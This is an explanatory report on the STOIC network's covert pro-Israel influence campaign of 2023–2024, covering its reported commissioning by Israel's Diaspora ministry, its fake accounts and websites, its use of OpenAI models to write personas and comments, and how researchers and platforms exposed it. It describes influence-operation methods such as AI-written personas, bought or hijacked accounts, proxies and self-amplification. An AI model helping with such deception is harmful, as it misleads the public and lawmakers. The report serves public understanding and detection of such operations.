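# Israel's covert AI-assisted influence campaign aimed at US lawmakers, 2023–2024

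## What was the campaign, and how did it start?

From October 2023, the Tel Aviv political marketing firm STOIC ran a network of fake social media accounts and websites that promoted Israel's position on the war in Gaza to Americans and Canadians, including members of the US Congress. It used OpenAI's models to write some of the text. Researchers and journalists exposed the network in the first half of 2024, and at the end of May, Meta and OpenAI announced that they had disrupted it. On 5 June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign, in a story reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024). The Israeli daily Haaretz reported the same in *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (2024). The ministry denies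 involvement.

OpenAI and Meta use different terms for this kind of activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers covert influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Meta's rules use a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behavior, which *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) defines as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. Fake accounts are those that pose as people who do not exist. Meta removes such networks for their conduct, whatever they post and whoever runs them, so its finding against STOIC was not a judgement on the firm's views about Gaza. OpenAI nicknamed STOIC's activity Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy and, according to its report *Operation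 "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the network's low engagement.

### The ministry, the firm and earlier campaigns

The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism is responsible for connecting Jews around the world with the state of Israel. Amichai Chikli, of the governing Likud party, headed it when the war began. A ministry spokesman told JNS, in *J’lem pans ‘NYT’ story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress*, that it "does not engage in disinformation campaigns".

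Hasbara, Hebrew for "explanation", is the Israeli term for the state's effort to explain and defend its conduct to foreign audiences. In English it is usually called public diplomacy, though critics prefer "propaganda". *Israeli Information Strategies and Maneuvers* (2025), a scholarly chapter, traces repeated failed attempts to organise it. Israel created a hasbara ministry in 1974 and abolished it a year later because other ministries kept competing with it. A national forum set up in 1996 for the same purpose failed because of the same rivalries. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the state comptroller, Israel's public auditor, again blamed a lack of coordination.

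Paid commenters who hide their employer also predate STOIC. In 2009, after the war in Gaza that Israel called Operation Cast Lead, the Foreign Ministry budgeted about $150,000 for the first stage of an "internet warfare team", according to The National's *Israel deploys cyber team to spread positive spin*. The ministry planned to recruit young Israelis with language skills, mostly recent graduates and demobilised soldiers. Ilan Shturman, the deputy director of the ministry's hasbara department, told the business newspaper Calcalist that they would write as ordinary citizens, using messages the ministry had prepared, and would not necessarily identify themselves as Israelis. BBC Online and Arabic sites were among his main targets. A ministry spokesman denied to The National that the team existed. Within days, Kuperboim opposed the plan in *Thought-police is here*, a column for the Israeli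 news site Ynet. Unlike the 2009 plan, which called for real people to conceal their employer, the 2023 campaign used invented people.

STOIC calls itself a political marketing and business intelligence firm and says that political and business strategists founded it in 2017. Its website offered data analysis, business intelligence models and AI "all in one place", according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers political influence operations around the world*. It promoted its ability to run campaigns with AI in LinkedIn posts that it later deleted. Haaretz reported that most of its business is abroad and involves mapping audiences and managing volunteers and digital campaigns. CTech reported that a search of Israel's company registry found no trace of the firm, though it may be registered under another name.

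### Why officials thought Israel was losing online

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that controlled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 240 hostages. Israel went to war in Gaza, and its officials soon concluded that they were losing the argument about the war on social media. Several of them told Haaretz that there had been a "grave failure" of hasbara, or public diplomacy. Israel lacked the accounts and tools to answer the large number of pro-Palestinian posts, some of which denied the massacre or the sexual violence in it. One official told Ynet that the country was "relying solely on civilian initiatives". In November Emmanuel Nahshon, who ran public diplomacy at the Foreign Ministry, said that a lack of funds had shut down its worldwide operation. CTech's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs shuts down global diplomacy activities*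 quotes him as saying, "We produce videos with our mobile phones." The budget department then agreed to advance NIS 100 million, about $26 million.

Sources disagree about how bad the disarray was. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a paper by an American think tank critical of Israeli policy, quotes the analyst Yaakov Katz on "too many cooks in the kitchen", but also argues that Israeli politicians have long blamed poor hasbara for the damage their policies did to the country's image. *Israeli Information Strategies and Maneuvers* treats the publicity drive that began on 8 October as coordinated from the top. That chapter cites one journalist's count that Israel ran 88 different adverts in some twenty countries between 7 and 19 October, for more than $7 million. Only around €50,000 of this open advertising money went to the United States, the target of the covert campaign, compared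 with €3.8 million in France.

Israel revived a Public Diplomacy Ministry at the start of 2023 and closed it within weeks of the 7 October attack. Its minister, Galit Distel Atbaryan, resigned on 12 October. In a statement carried by Israel National News, she said the National Public Diplomacy Directorate had decided at the beginning of that week to make the Diaspora ministry responsible for public diplomacy abroad, alongside the Foreign Ministry. She added that the Diaspora ministry had far more staff, money and powers, while her own had received its first budget only 17 weeks earlier. The Jerusalem Post reported that the government moved the closed ministry's NIS 23.8 million to rebuilding towns near the Gaza border. The Diaspora ministry, under Amichai Chikli, therefore took over the work without that budget.

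Haaretz reports that the Diaspora ministry became the "key player" with this closure. By Distel Atbaryan's account, the ministry took on that role slightly earlier, in the first days of the war, before the meetings that led to the campaign.

### The October meetings and the $2 million

That month, dozens of Israeli tech start-ups received emails and WhatsApp messages inviting them to urgent meetings to become "digital soldiers" for Israel. The Times, which saw the messages, reported that some came from government officials and others from start-ups and incubators. The first meeting took place in Tel Aviv in mid-October. Three attendees recalled an informal gathering where Israelis could offer their technical skills to the war effort, and said that members of several ministries took part. In recordings of the meetings, speakers tell participants that they can be "warriors for Israel" and raise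 the idea of "digital campaigns" on the country's behalf.

Volunteers from the same industry were already working openly, with official support. One group, Israel Tech Guard, built Words of Iron, a tool that generated replies to hostile posts for real users to share. Its founder described it as a joint initiative with several government offices, including the Diaspora ministry, according to *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Israeli officials told the Times that the Diaspora ministry had also commissioned a covert campaign aimed at the United States and hired STOIC to run it. One official added that other companies may have received contracts for further campaigns.

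The Times saw an internal message that put the campaign's budget at about $2 million. Sheera Frenkel, who reported the story, told PBS (2024) that the emails named a budget of "up to" $2 million and that how much the ministry spent is unknown. Frenkel had seen companies offer similar campaigns for as little as $15,000 and as much as tens of millions, so the sum was neither trivial nor exceptional. It was small compared with what the ministry spent on open and semi-open advocacy. In *Israeli Documents Show Expansive Covert U.S. Influence Campaign*, an investigation with The Guardian, Poulson counted at least NIS 32 million (about $8.6 million) in government advocacy spending that Chikli oversaw from October to May.

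### An operator outside the government

In Haaretz's account of how the campaign began, hasbara officials concluded that Israel lacked "digital assets" and decided to acquire some, including avatars, the newspaper's term for fake accounts elaborate enough to pass for real people. The Diaspora ministry held several meetings with people and organisations in the field. An Israeli organisation, which Haaretz does not name, acquired a system for running online influence campaigns. The parties agreed to finance official campaigns, support volunteer ones, and launch at least one without officially attributing it to the Israeli government.

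In January 2024, Haaretz reported on the purchase of such a system, before anyone had connected it with STOIC. According to a summary in the Palestine Chronicle (2024), a pro-Palestinian outlet, the system included tools for mapping online audiences, automatically creating websites and tailored content, and monitoring social media. Some of these tools had been built for business and political campaigns. The story also described a weekly "hasbara forum" of ministries, the army, the security services, tech firms, volunteers and Jewish organisations. The Prime Minister's Office denied the report and said that Israel conducts its hasbara abroad "openly".

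According to Haaretz, the campaign used an outsider for fear that exposure could entangle Israel in a crisis. One candidate for the job was Voices of Israel, a company that runs pro-Israel advocacy abroad and received half of its original funding from the state. Poulson writes that the Ministry of Strategic Affairs began planning the company in 2017 as a vehicle "outside the government". Gilad Erdan, then the minister, imagined a "PR commando unit". The company was first called Solomon's Sling, then became Concert in 2018 and Voices of Israel in 2022. Israel's freedom of information law does not cover it.

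Voices of Israel was available. The government announced in a budget document of 1 November 2023, which Poulson found, that the company would freeze its earlier campaigns and work on the war. That same month Chikli told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel should "be on the offensive", especially in the United States, and spoke of 80 programmes to be done "in the 'Concert' way". But the company's website advertised its joint venture with the state, under the ministry's leadership, which would have been a serious drawback for an operation that had to be deniable. Haaretz does not say whether that is why STOIC got the work instead. Voices of Israel denied any connection with the campaign.

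*Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA* (Benjakob, 2024), Haaretz's first story on the network, reported that the three supposed news outlets at its centre had opened before the war but became active only after it began. Their early opening does not fit easily with a campaign conceived in October, though an operator could have used dormant accounts it already owned, or bought some, to start quickly. The findings came from FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog that tracks misinformation, whose researchers could not tell in March 2024 who was behind the outlets.

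### Why Congress mattered

Congress funds American military aid to Israel, and the fake accounts urged its members to continue that funding. During the campaign, President Joe Biden signed a military aid package for Israel that the Times put at $15 billion. Support for such aid was weakening among Biden's fellow Democrats. Huo (2024), in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that many of them were questioning the aid as civilian deaths in Gaza rose. The party's younger progressive wing wanted Biden to restrict it and demand a ceasefire.

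The accounts concentrated on more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House of Representatives, and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Benjakob saw this as an attempt to counter Black Democrats' support for Palestinians. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist at the University of Westminster who has written about hasbara, similarly told Huo that the campaigns were meant to break a sense of solidarity between two groups that both felt oppressed. That does not explain why Ritchie Torres of New York, who was already outspokenly pro-Israel, received the most comments. FakeReporter's researchers guessed that the operators were more interested in reaching the Black users who read Torres's comment section than in winning Torres's vote.

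The Quincy Institute points out that for decades Israel could rely largely on American citizens and their organisations, such as the lobby group AIPAC, to make its case in Washington. Social media experts told the Times that the covert campaign was the first documented case of the Israeli government organising an effort to influence the US government.

### Key dates

- 7 October 2023: Hamas attacks southern Israel, and the war in Gaza begins.
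- 12 October 2023: Galit Distel Atbaryan resigns as public diplomacy minister.
- Mid-October 2023: tech workers and officials meet in Tel Aviv; the campaign starts the same month.
- 16 January 2024: Haaretz reports that Israel has bought a system for mass online influence campaigns.
- 14 February 2024: DFRLab describes suspicious accounts on X attacking UNRWA, the United Nations agency that serves Palestinian refugees.
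- 19 March 2024: FakeReporter and Haaretz describe the network and the US lawmakers it targeted.
- 29 and 30 May 2024: Meta, then OpenAI, name STOIC as the operator.
- 5 June 2024: The New York Times and Haaretz report that the Diaspora ministry commissioned the campaign, which the ministry denies.

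## How did the fake accounts, websites and ChatGPT work together?

STOIC's operators needed accounts with invented owners, web pages to link to and a steady supply of short comments, which they posted where politicians' followers would see them. They used OpenAI's models to help invent the owners and write some of the text, and relied on methods older than ChatGPT for the rest.

### Getting the accounts

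Franklin and colleagues found that the operators used fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, as well as real people's accounts that someone else had taken over. Meta's automated systems disabled a large portion of these accounts before its investigators started looking. The operators kept adding replacements, which they probably bought from account farms, businesses that create accounts in bulk and sell them. They also sent their traffic through proxies, or relay servers, in North America to make users in Israel appear to be in the United States or Canada.

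DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* describes possible visible signs of the takeovers. On 11 February 2024, twelve accounts replaced their profile pictures with computer-generated faces, some minutes apart. Other accounts still displayed old photographs, probably of their former owners, or had earlier posted in different languages. Twelve accounts on X had apparently been silent for years. Some accounts posted single words on successive days, which made them look active.

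FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (March 2024) gives the fullest count of the early network, covering 449 accounts on X and 148 on Facebook. Of the 338 X accounts at the network's core, 225 were created in September 2023, about 85% of them on 25 September. That was twelve days before the Hamas attack, so these accounts, like the supposed news outlets, were older than the campaign.

Haaretz reported that STOIC also had a platform called Ma'acher, which let it create fake accounts in bulk and activate them on several social networks at once. Other STOIC programs profiled target audiences and adapted content to them. Nobody has published figures for how many accounts came from the software, from farms and from hijacking.

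### Inventing the people

The operators also used OpenAI's models to create fictional personas and short biographies for the accounts, based on variables such as age, gender and location. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full report behind its May announcement, describes this process.

Many accounts began with a self-introduction. Benjakob quotes one from "David Taylor", supposedly a middle-aged Jewish American man, but the account's photograph showed a young Black man. Another account claimed to belong to an African American man but had a picture of a woman. The New York Times reported that at least two accounts with photographs of Black men had posted about being a "middle-aged Jewish woman". Mistakes like these would be likely if the text and the picture came from separate steps and no one compared them.

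Many of the accounts' pictures were made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of AI than ChatGPT, in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. OpenAI notes that anyone can download such faces from the internet, but the operators used the same face on several accounts, and two accounts with the same face sometimes replied to the same post. DFRLab found a Facebook account called "Lia Reed" whose picture was still labeled with its source, the website This Person Does Not Exist. Other pictures were stolen, including one of the actress Lisa Edelstein.

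The fake accounts also reused names. FakeReporter found the name "Keisha Thompson" on five X accounts, with usernames such as RodriguezM12319. Although the campaign concentrated on Black politicians, the most common persona in the core group was a white man, followed by a white woman.

### Eight names, seven websites

The accounts promoted eight brands. FakeReporter found the first three by March, and its second report under the same title, *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (5 June 2024), added five. FakeReporter and Haaretz identified the intended audiences of some brands. For Non-Agenda, UnFold Magazine, The Moral Alliance and The Good Samaritan, the audiences listed in the table are partly inferred from the brands' content.

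| Name | What it posed as | Apparent audience |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Agenda | General news site with a liberal outlook | Progressive news readers |
| UnFold Magazine | Magazine about Israel and the Jewish world | Readers interested in Jewish life |
| The Moral Alliance | Non-partisan group celebrating Western morals | Christians and liberals |
| The Good Samaritan | Monitor of antisemitism at US universities | Students and others worried about campuses |
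| United Citizens for Canada | Non-profit founded by worried citizens | Canadians |
| Arab Slave Trade | Historical reference site | Black Americans |
| Serenity Now! | Anarchist manifesto | Young Americans on the far left |
| The Human Fellowship | Group promoting shared values | Unclear |

Published counts differ because each covers a different part of this list. The Times counted the three brands from March as fake news sites. Only Non-Agenda and UnFold had working websites at that point, while The Moral Alliance existed on social media and linked to other outlets. OpenAI listed four domains, those of Non-Agenda, UnFold, The Good Samaritan and United Citizens for Canada, but said its lists were not exhaustive. Franklin and colleagues mentioned "several" branded websites without giving a number. The five sites in FakeReporter's June report are The Good Samaritan and the four below it in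 the table. Counting each site once gives seven websites, plus The Moral Alliance. FakeReporter later found a web address for The Moral Alliance too, but it redirected visitors to The Good Samaritan.

Some of the sites had taken much more work than others. The Good Samaritan had an interactive map that marked universities green for "safe" or red for unsafe for Jewish students. Clicking on a university brought up figures for reported antisemitic incidents, its statement on the war and a list of alleged hate groups on campus. FakeReporter could not establish where the data came from. Arab Slave Trade was largely copied from Wikipedia, with links to books on Amazon.

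Serenity Now! told anarchists to oppose a Palestinian state because they should oppose all states, and called support for Palestine dangerous to the progressive movement. FakeReporter could not work out what The Human Fellowship was for and found no social media accounts attached to it. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) later showed that The Human Fellowship did have an X account, with two followers.

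### What OpenAI's models wrote

According to OpenAI, the operators used its models to generate and edit web articles and social media comments in English and Hebrew, along with personas and biographies for the fake accounts. They also used the models to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, the country's trade union federation, but the models refused to supply personal information.

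That is the only refusal OpenAI reports in this case. Its rules forbid deceiving people about who wrote something, but a request for a short comment on campus safety looks harmless on its own. The operators deceived readers later, when they posted the comment under an invented name. OpenAI refers throughout to "our models", while the press named ChatGPT.

No source gives the share of the campaign's text that AI wrote. The Times reported that ChatGPT generated "many" of the posts, and Meta judged that "some" of the comments on its platforms were likely AI-generated. OpenAI found that all five operations in its report mixed AI output with older kinds of material, such as hand-written text and copied memes. Two years after it began publishing such reports, OpenAI described the same practice among covert operators generally in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

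The websites copied much of their content. Non-Agenda and UnFold took articles from outlets including CNN, The Guardian and The Times of Israel, and published them either whole or in what Benjakob describes as apparently automatic rewrites. By early March, UnFold had published only two articles that FakeReporter considered original. Non-Agenda also ran stories on climate change and the Oscars, which the researchers thought were meant to attract readers with no interest in politics.

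The comments show signs of both methods. One sentence, "I gotta reevaluate my opinions due to this new information", appeared in 118 posts that shared pro-Israel articles. A language model can easily produce 118 different versions of a sentence, so the repetition looks more like pasting from a list. The comments about UNRWA came in many slightly different wordings, beginning "Disturbingly", "Shockingly" or "Disturbing reports claim". A model or a simple template could have produced these.

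United Citizens for Canada also posted an AI-altered video in which a Muslim man calls for sharia law in Canada. FakeReporter identified the alteration but not the tool used, and OpenAI does not list video among what its models made for STOIC.

### Posting the comments and faking a response

The fake accounts had few real followers, so they tried to reach other people's by replying to politicians, journalists, news organisations and influencers, often with a link to one of the campaign's sites and a line such as "Have you seen this?" On Reddit, fake accounts linked to the supposed news articles.

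The comments could be unrelated to the posts they answered, as in one reply that the Times described. On 8 December 2023, Representative Ritchie Torres posted on X about fire safety, and a fake account answered, "Hamas is perpetrating the conflict", with a hashtag about the persecution of Jews. FakeReporter's caption to what appears to be the same reply has "perpetuating", which makes better sense. The operators evidently picked Torres's account without regard to the post, and the sentence was general enough to go under any post. It is unknown whether a model wrote the five-word sentence, which a person could have typed just as quickly.

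Many of the comments on Facebook did not relate to the posts above them, a habit that Franklin and colleagues associate with spam and unsophisticated campaigns. OpenAI found a comment about Qatar "buying up" America under a post by the television host Laura Ingraham about Donald Trump's taste in music. The models could write relevant replies, and a Russian network in the same OpenAI report used them to respond to specific Telegram posts. STOIC's operators seem instead to have generated comments by topic and then distributed them.

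The campaign also used fake accounts to engage with its own posts. On Instagram and X, one set of accounts posted short texts and a second set replied. OpenAI's models wrote both the posts and the replies. On Instagram, DFRLab found the same eighteen accounts leaving similar comments on many of United Citizens for Canada's posts. A post by The Moral Alliance's Facebook page, which had one follower at the time, received 17 comments and 448 shares.

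FakeReporter sorted 31,166 mentions of other accounts on X, excluding those of commercial accounts. Nearly a third were internal to the network, with 16% naming its own brands and 15% its own fake accounts. FakeReporter also found accounts that only occasionally shared or replied to the campaign's posts and otherwise advertised products such as a Thai gambling game or cryptocurrency. These accounts appear to have been paid to amplify the campaign. Meta likewise concluded that the campaign had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

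### Which lawmakers the accounts targeted

In Benjakob's list of the lawmakers who received the most replies, Torres is followed by Joe Neguse, Hank Johnson, Cori Bush and Lucy McBath, and then by Hakeem Jeffries and Raphael Warnock. Bush and Jamaal Bowman, who is further down the list, were among the sharpest critics of Israel in Congress, so the operators did not target only members who already agreed with them. On Jeffries's Facebook page, the accounts asked whether he had seen a report that the United Nations employed members of Hamas in Gaza.

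The Times, citing FakeReporter's analysis, reported that the accounts targeted "more than a dozen" lawmakers. Politico, also drawing on FakeReporter, gave a much larger figure of at least 128 members of Congress, according to Dier's *Israel Targets 128 US Lawmakers With Trolls* (2024). The figures could both be right if the accounts concentrated on the dozen or so and the 128 include anyone they approached. The longer list includes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. According to the opening of Politico's story, quoted in a forum thread titled *Israel targeted more than 120 US lawmakers in disinformation campaign*, around 600 fake profiles posted more than 2,000 coordinated comments a week.

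In a well-known calculation from March, FakeReporter found that 85% of the politicians targeted on X were Democrats and that 90% of those Democrats were Black. These percentages can't describe the people on the longer list of 128, because that would mean about 98 Black Democrats, and Congress had only about 60 Black members. They must describe a smaller group or count mentions instead of people. They still show that the accounts focused on Black Democrats in the first months. On Facebook, most of the comments went to 45 politicians, the majority of them Black Democrats.

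### From Jewish history to UNRWA, Canada and Qatar

The campaign changed subjects several times. It began with Zionism, Jewish history, Jewish Americans' role in the civil rights movement and Hamas's sexual violence on 7 October. In December, as Congress questioned university presidents about antisemitism, the accounts repeated that Harvard, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania were "not safe for Jews".

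At the end of January 2024, the campaign turned to UNRWA. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had reported on an Israeli intelligence dossier alleging that a tenth of the agency's staff in Gaza had ties to Hamas. DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) identified more than 130 X accounts spreading such allegations. On 30 January, all three original brands posted the same screenshot of the Journal's article. Benjakob wrote in March that the campaign was amplifying real reports and not spreading disinformation, but some of the comments went further than the reporting by claiming that reports "confirm" the dossier's allegations.

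United Citizens for Canada appeared on 18 February with a different message, that Muslim immigrants threatened the country's liberal values. Its supporters took this message to Canadian journalists, asking Rosemary Barton of the broadcaster CBC whether she had noticed a post about "Sharia in Canada". The group also posted a photograph as evidence that extremism was "happening right here", but the photograph was taken in India in 2006. Haaretz and FakeReporter describe this material as Islamophobic.

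In late April, when pro-Palestinian protests were spreading across American universities, the accounts started promoting The Good Samaritan. OpenAI also found a group of posts that portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. DFRLab later examined more than fifty X accounts that carried the same message in April and May, that Qatar was paying for the protests. Many of their replies went to Republicans, including Ted Cruz, Tom Cotton and Dan Crenshaw. The accounts' biographies seem to follow a template. One Ottawa resident was a "lover of hockey and the outdoors", another a "lover of hockey and maple syrup". Although at least twelve of the accounts linked to The Good Samaritan, DFRLab considers a connection to STOIC's network possible but unproven.

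### Trade unions, India and Ghana

Some of STOIC's activity had no visible connection to Gaza. One group of accounts praised the Histadrut and its leaders in Hebrew. In early May 2024 the network began posting in English about India's general election, attacking the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and praising the opposition Congress party. OpenAI disrupted some of this work within 24 hours after it began. The operators also appeared to be preparing a campaign for Ghana.

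OpenAI classed STOIC as a "for-hire" operator, and this range of subjects suggests it had several clients, though nobody has identified who paid for the work on the Histadrut, India or Ghana. Israel's Diaspora ministry had no obvious reason to fund attacks on the party of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Some accounts that had posted about Canada switched to the United States, India or the Histadrut, and one X account went from Canada to India within the first four days of May. An account's presence in STOIC's network therefore doesn't show which client a particular post served.

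## How was it exposed, and how strong is the evidence against STOIC and the ministry?

Outside researchers found the network in early 2024 by reading public posts, but for months none of them could tell who ran it. Meta and OpenAI named STOIC at the end of May, and a week later two newspapers named the Diaspora ministry as its client. The evidence against STOIC is considerably stronger than the evidence against the ministry.

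### The first sightings

In January, before anyone had noticed the accounts, Haaretz reported the purchase of an influence system. The report relied on "numerous sources with knowledge of the matter", according to a Haaretz post that The Palestine Chronicle reproduced. In March, Benjakob added that the system had at some point passed to a civilian body, probably a government agency. Haaretz later described the purchase and the campaign as parts of one series of decisions, but did not say that the system was STOIC's own platform, Ma'acher.

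On 2 February, Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, posted on X about a group of accounts attacking UNRWA. FakeReporter credits Jones with noticing that the accounts used stolen profile pictures and that most were created on the same date. Jones also reported that the websites of Non-Agenda and The Moral Alliance used the same server.

DFRLab followed on 14 February with a study based on account creation dates, names, pictures and posting times, all publicly available on X. Of 114 accounts that showed several signs of being fake, 111 were created on 25 or 28 September 2023, and 108 used stock photographs. On 1 February, more than eighty accounts together posted the same claim about UNRWA over 250 times. Three posted it within one minute, in replies to Representative Ritchie Torres, Senator Jeff Merkley and the journalist Mehdi Hasan.

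Chance cannot plausibly explain this pattern, so someone was coordinating the accounts. DFRLab did not name the operator, and a government, a contractor or a group of private supporters could each have bought accounts in bulk and pasted in the same lines.

Jones's posts drew enough attention on X to prompt an investigation by FakeReporter, which added evidence from the websites. Non-Agenda and UnFold had once shared an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Their pages also contained the same Google tag, a snippet of code that site owners use to measure traffic. A tag normally belongs to one customer's account, so it is better evidence of common ownership than an IP address, although someone who copies a page's code can copy the tag with it. One fake account had Hebrew letters in its username, apparently a typing error. This suggested that the operator used a Hebrew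 keyboard, but many people do. Benjakob wrote on 19 March that social media analysis alone could not identify the operators or their funders.

Nine days later DFRLab described United Citizens for Canada, which its researchers had found by continuing to watch the UNRWA accounts. Some of those accounts had started liking and reposting the group's posts. Accounts in both networks also promoted Non-Agenda and The Moral Alliance, and a Facebook account called "Alicia Miller" had the same name and stolen photograph as an account on X. Despite these overlaps, DFRLab thought it was difficult to establish a direct connection between the networks or to say who was behind either one. By then Meta had told the researchers that it was removing the accounts on its platforms.

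### How Meta got to STOIC

Meta began its inquiry because of DFRLab's February study. Franklin and colleagues write that the study, which dealt only with X, led them to matching activity on Facebook and Instagram. They were still investigating when DFRLab published its Canadian findings, and they confirmed that both sets of accounts belonged to the same operation, which DFRLab had not been able to prove from outside.

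Meta "found links to STOIC", even though the operators had hidden themselves fairly carefully. It banned the firm, removed more than 500 accounts and sent a letter demanding that STOIC stop. OpenAI named STOIC the next day, after investigating the use of its own models.

Platforms have records that outside researchers lack, typically including the IP addresses and devices people log in from, the phone numbers and email addresses they register, and any payments they make. An operator who forgets to switch on a proxy once, or who opens a fake account and a personal one on the same phone, can expose the whole network. Meta has not said whether anything like this happened here. Its only published explanation for naming the firm is the phrase about links, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

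One reason to trust Meta's attribution to STOIC is that the company evidently did not name an operator every time it had a lead. In the same report, Meta listed a network aimed at Moldova and Madagascar as being of unknown origin, although its investigators had traced some of the network's traffic to Lithuania and the Transnistria region of Moldova.

Platform records can still point to the wrong company, because account farms sell to many customers and people from different companies may share an office network. OpenAI had different records from Meta's and named the same firm, which makes such a mistake less likely. But the two findings may not be fully independent, since companies that investigate influence operations often share leads.

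### The websites and their code

FakeReporter's June report, published a week after Meta named the firm, supplied evidence that outsiders could examine. The researchers started with The Good Samaritan, the campus site. A description in the page's code, which ordinary visitors do not see, mentioned "Moral Alliances". They put sentences from the site into search engines and found two web addresses in The Moral Alliance's name. They then looked up the IP address behind one of them and found United Citizens for Canada, Arab Slave Trade, Serenity Now! and The Human Fellowship at the same IP address.

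FakeReporter concluded that the same operator ran all the websites. A shared address alone would not show this, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers' sites on one machine. But the search returned only a handful of sites, and several had closely related political themes. The Human Fellowship's pages also mentioned The Moral Alliance a few times, apparently because someone had reused the text and forgotten to change the name. It is therefore unlikely that unrelated sites shared the address by chance. However, the address links the websites only to one another, not to STOIC.

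For that, FakeReporter relied on the websites' source code, which the operators had accidentally left exposed through Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The code contained a reference to an account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The account's username closely resembled the name of a STOIC co-founder, whom the firm's website listed as its chief technology officer.

The account had two public items. One was called "stoico_back", and "stoico" matches the firm's web domain. The other, "farm_back", was a basic tool for creating and managing social media users. Both disappeared after FakeReporter documented them.

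Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), a version of Huo's report for NPR, places the word "stoico" in the websites' code. FakeReporter's report places it on the GitHub account. A reference to the firm in the websites' code would link them to it directly. In FakeReporter's version, the link has two steps, from the code to a GitHub user and from that user to the firm, and either could be wrong.

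Anyone can open a GitHub account under someone else's name. Programmers also reuse each other's public code, so a project can contain a reference to an account whose owner never worked on it. The co-founder might have built the websites without the firm's involvement. "farm_back" shows that the account's owner had software for running social media users, but not that anyone used it to create the accounts in this network. FakeReporter also knew by then which firm it was looking for, which makes a match easier to find.

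These objections are weaker because the code is not the only evidence. Meta had identified the same small company from its own records, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a stray reference also led there. A forger could have planted the reference after Meta's announcement, but only with access to the websites' code.

STOIC has not answered the evidence or offered another explanation. It declined Haaretz's repeated requests for comment and did not respond to The New York Times or NPR. The Canadian Press, in a report carried by the Medicine Hat News, could not reach the firm, whose LinkedIn page had recently disappeared and whose website gave no contact details. This silence adds little to the case, because a company with confidential clients has reasons to keep quiet whether or not it is guilty. Even JNS, in an article sympathetic to the ministry, reported that Meta and OpenAI had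 corroborated STOIC's role. The evidence that STOIC ran the network is about as strong as it can be without a confession or a court case.

No one could have identified the firm from the network's methods alone. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Haaretz and the non-profit Forbidden Stories have found numerous Israeli companies carrying out similar operations. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes a later network with many of the same features, including accounts opened around the same time, apparent hijackings and AI-generated pictures. Some of its posts supported Donald Trump against Joe Biden. It is not known whether this later network had any connection with STOIC.

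### What the newspapers had on the ministry

Neither Meta nor OpenAI mentioned the Israeli government in its findings on STOIC, and FakeReporter's June report does not name the ministry. Meta's omission is not a sign that the government was uninvolved, because a ministry can pay a contractor without leaving any trace on Facebook. Franklin and colleagues were evidently willing to name political sponsors when they thought they had the evidence, though. In the same Meta report, they connected a Bangladeshi network to people associated with the governing party and described a Russian one as working for the presidential administration.

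The claim that the ministry commissioned the campaign therefore depends on reporting by the Times and Haaretz. The Times verified it with four current and former members of the ministry and with documents. It described its sources as "officials involved in the effort", which suggests at least some had direct knowledge. Four insiders is a substantial number for such a story, but readers do not know their names or jobs, how many had left the ministry, or whether each had firsthand knowledge of the contract.

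The documents the Times described vary in how much they could prove. The invitations to the October meetings and the recordings of them show officials and tech workers discussing digital campaigns for Israel, but an open campaign by volunteers using their own names could have begun the same way. The message that set a budget of about $2 million is more specific, but the Times did not say who wrote it.

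The Times attributes its crucial claim, that the ministry hired STOIC, to "the officials and the documents" together. It quotes no document that names the firm and reproduces none of the material, so readers cannot tell whether the documents link the ministry to STOIC or only the people interviewed did. A contract, invoice or payment record would settle the question.

Haaretz reached the same conclusion from its own sources, also unnamed, but described the arrangement differently. The Times reported that the ministry hired STOIC, while Haaretz reported that the ministry commissioned the campaign and "a different party" carried it out, after an unnamed Israeli organisation had acquired the influence system. The different party could be STOIC, or there could have been an intermediary between the ministry and the firm. Reports based on separate sources often have small differences like this,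 and their agreement on the main point is some evidence for it. But the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, and neither has explained how the money reached STOIC.

A source in the ministry also confirmed to Haaretz that it funds unofficial campaigns as well as official ones. This makes the allegation more believable, but the remark was about the ministry's general practice and could refer to support for volunteer groups that work under their own names. STOIC's website said that its co-founder had worked on seven political campaigns in three countries, including for Likud, Chikli's party. People in government may have known the firm through that work, but this doesn't show that they hired it in 2023.

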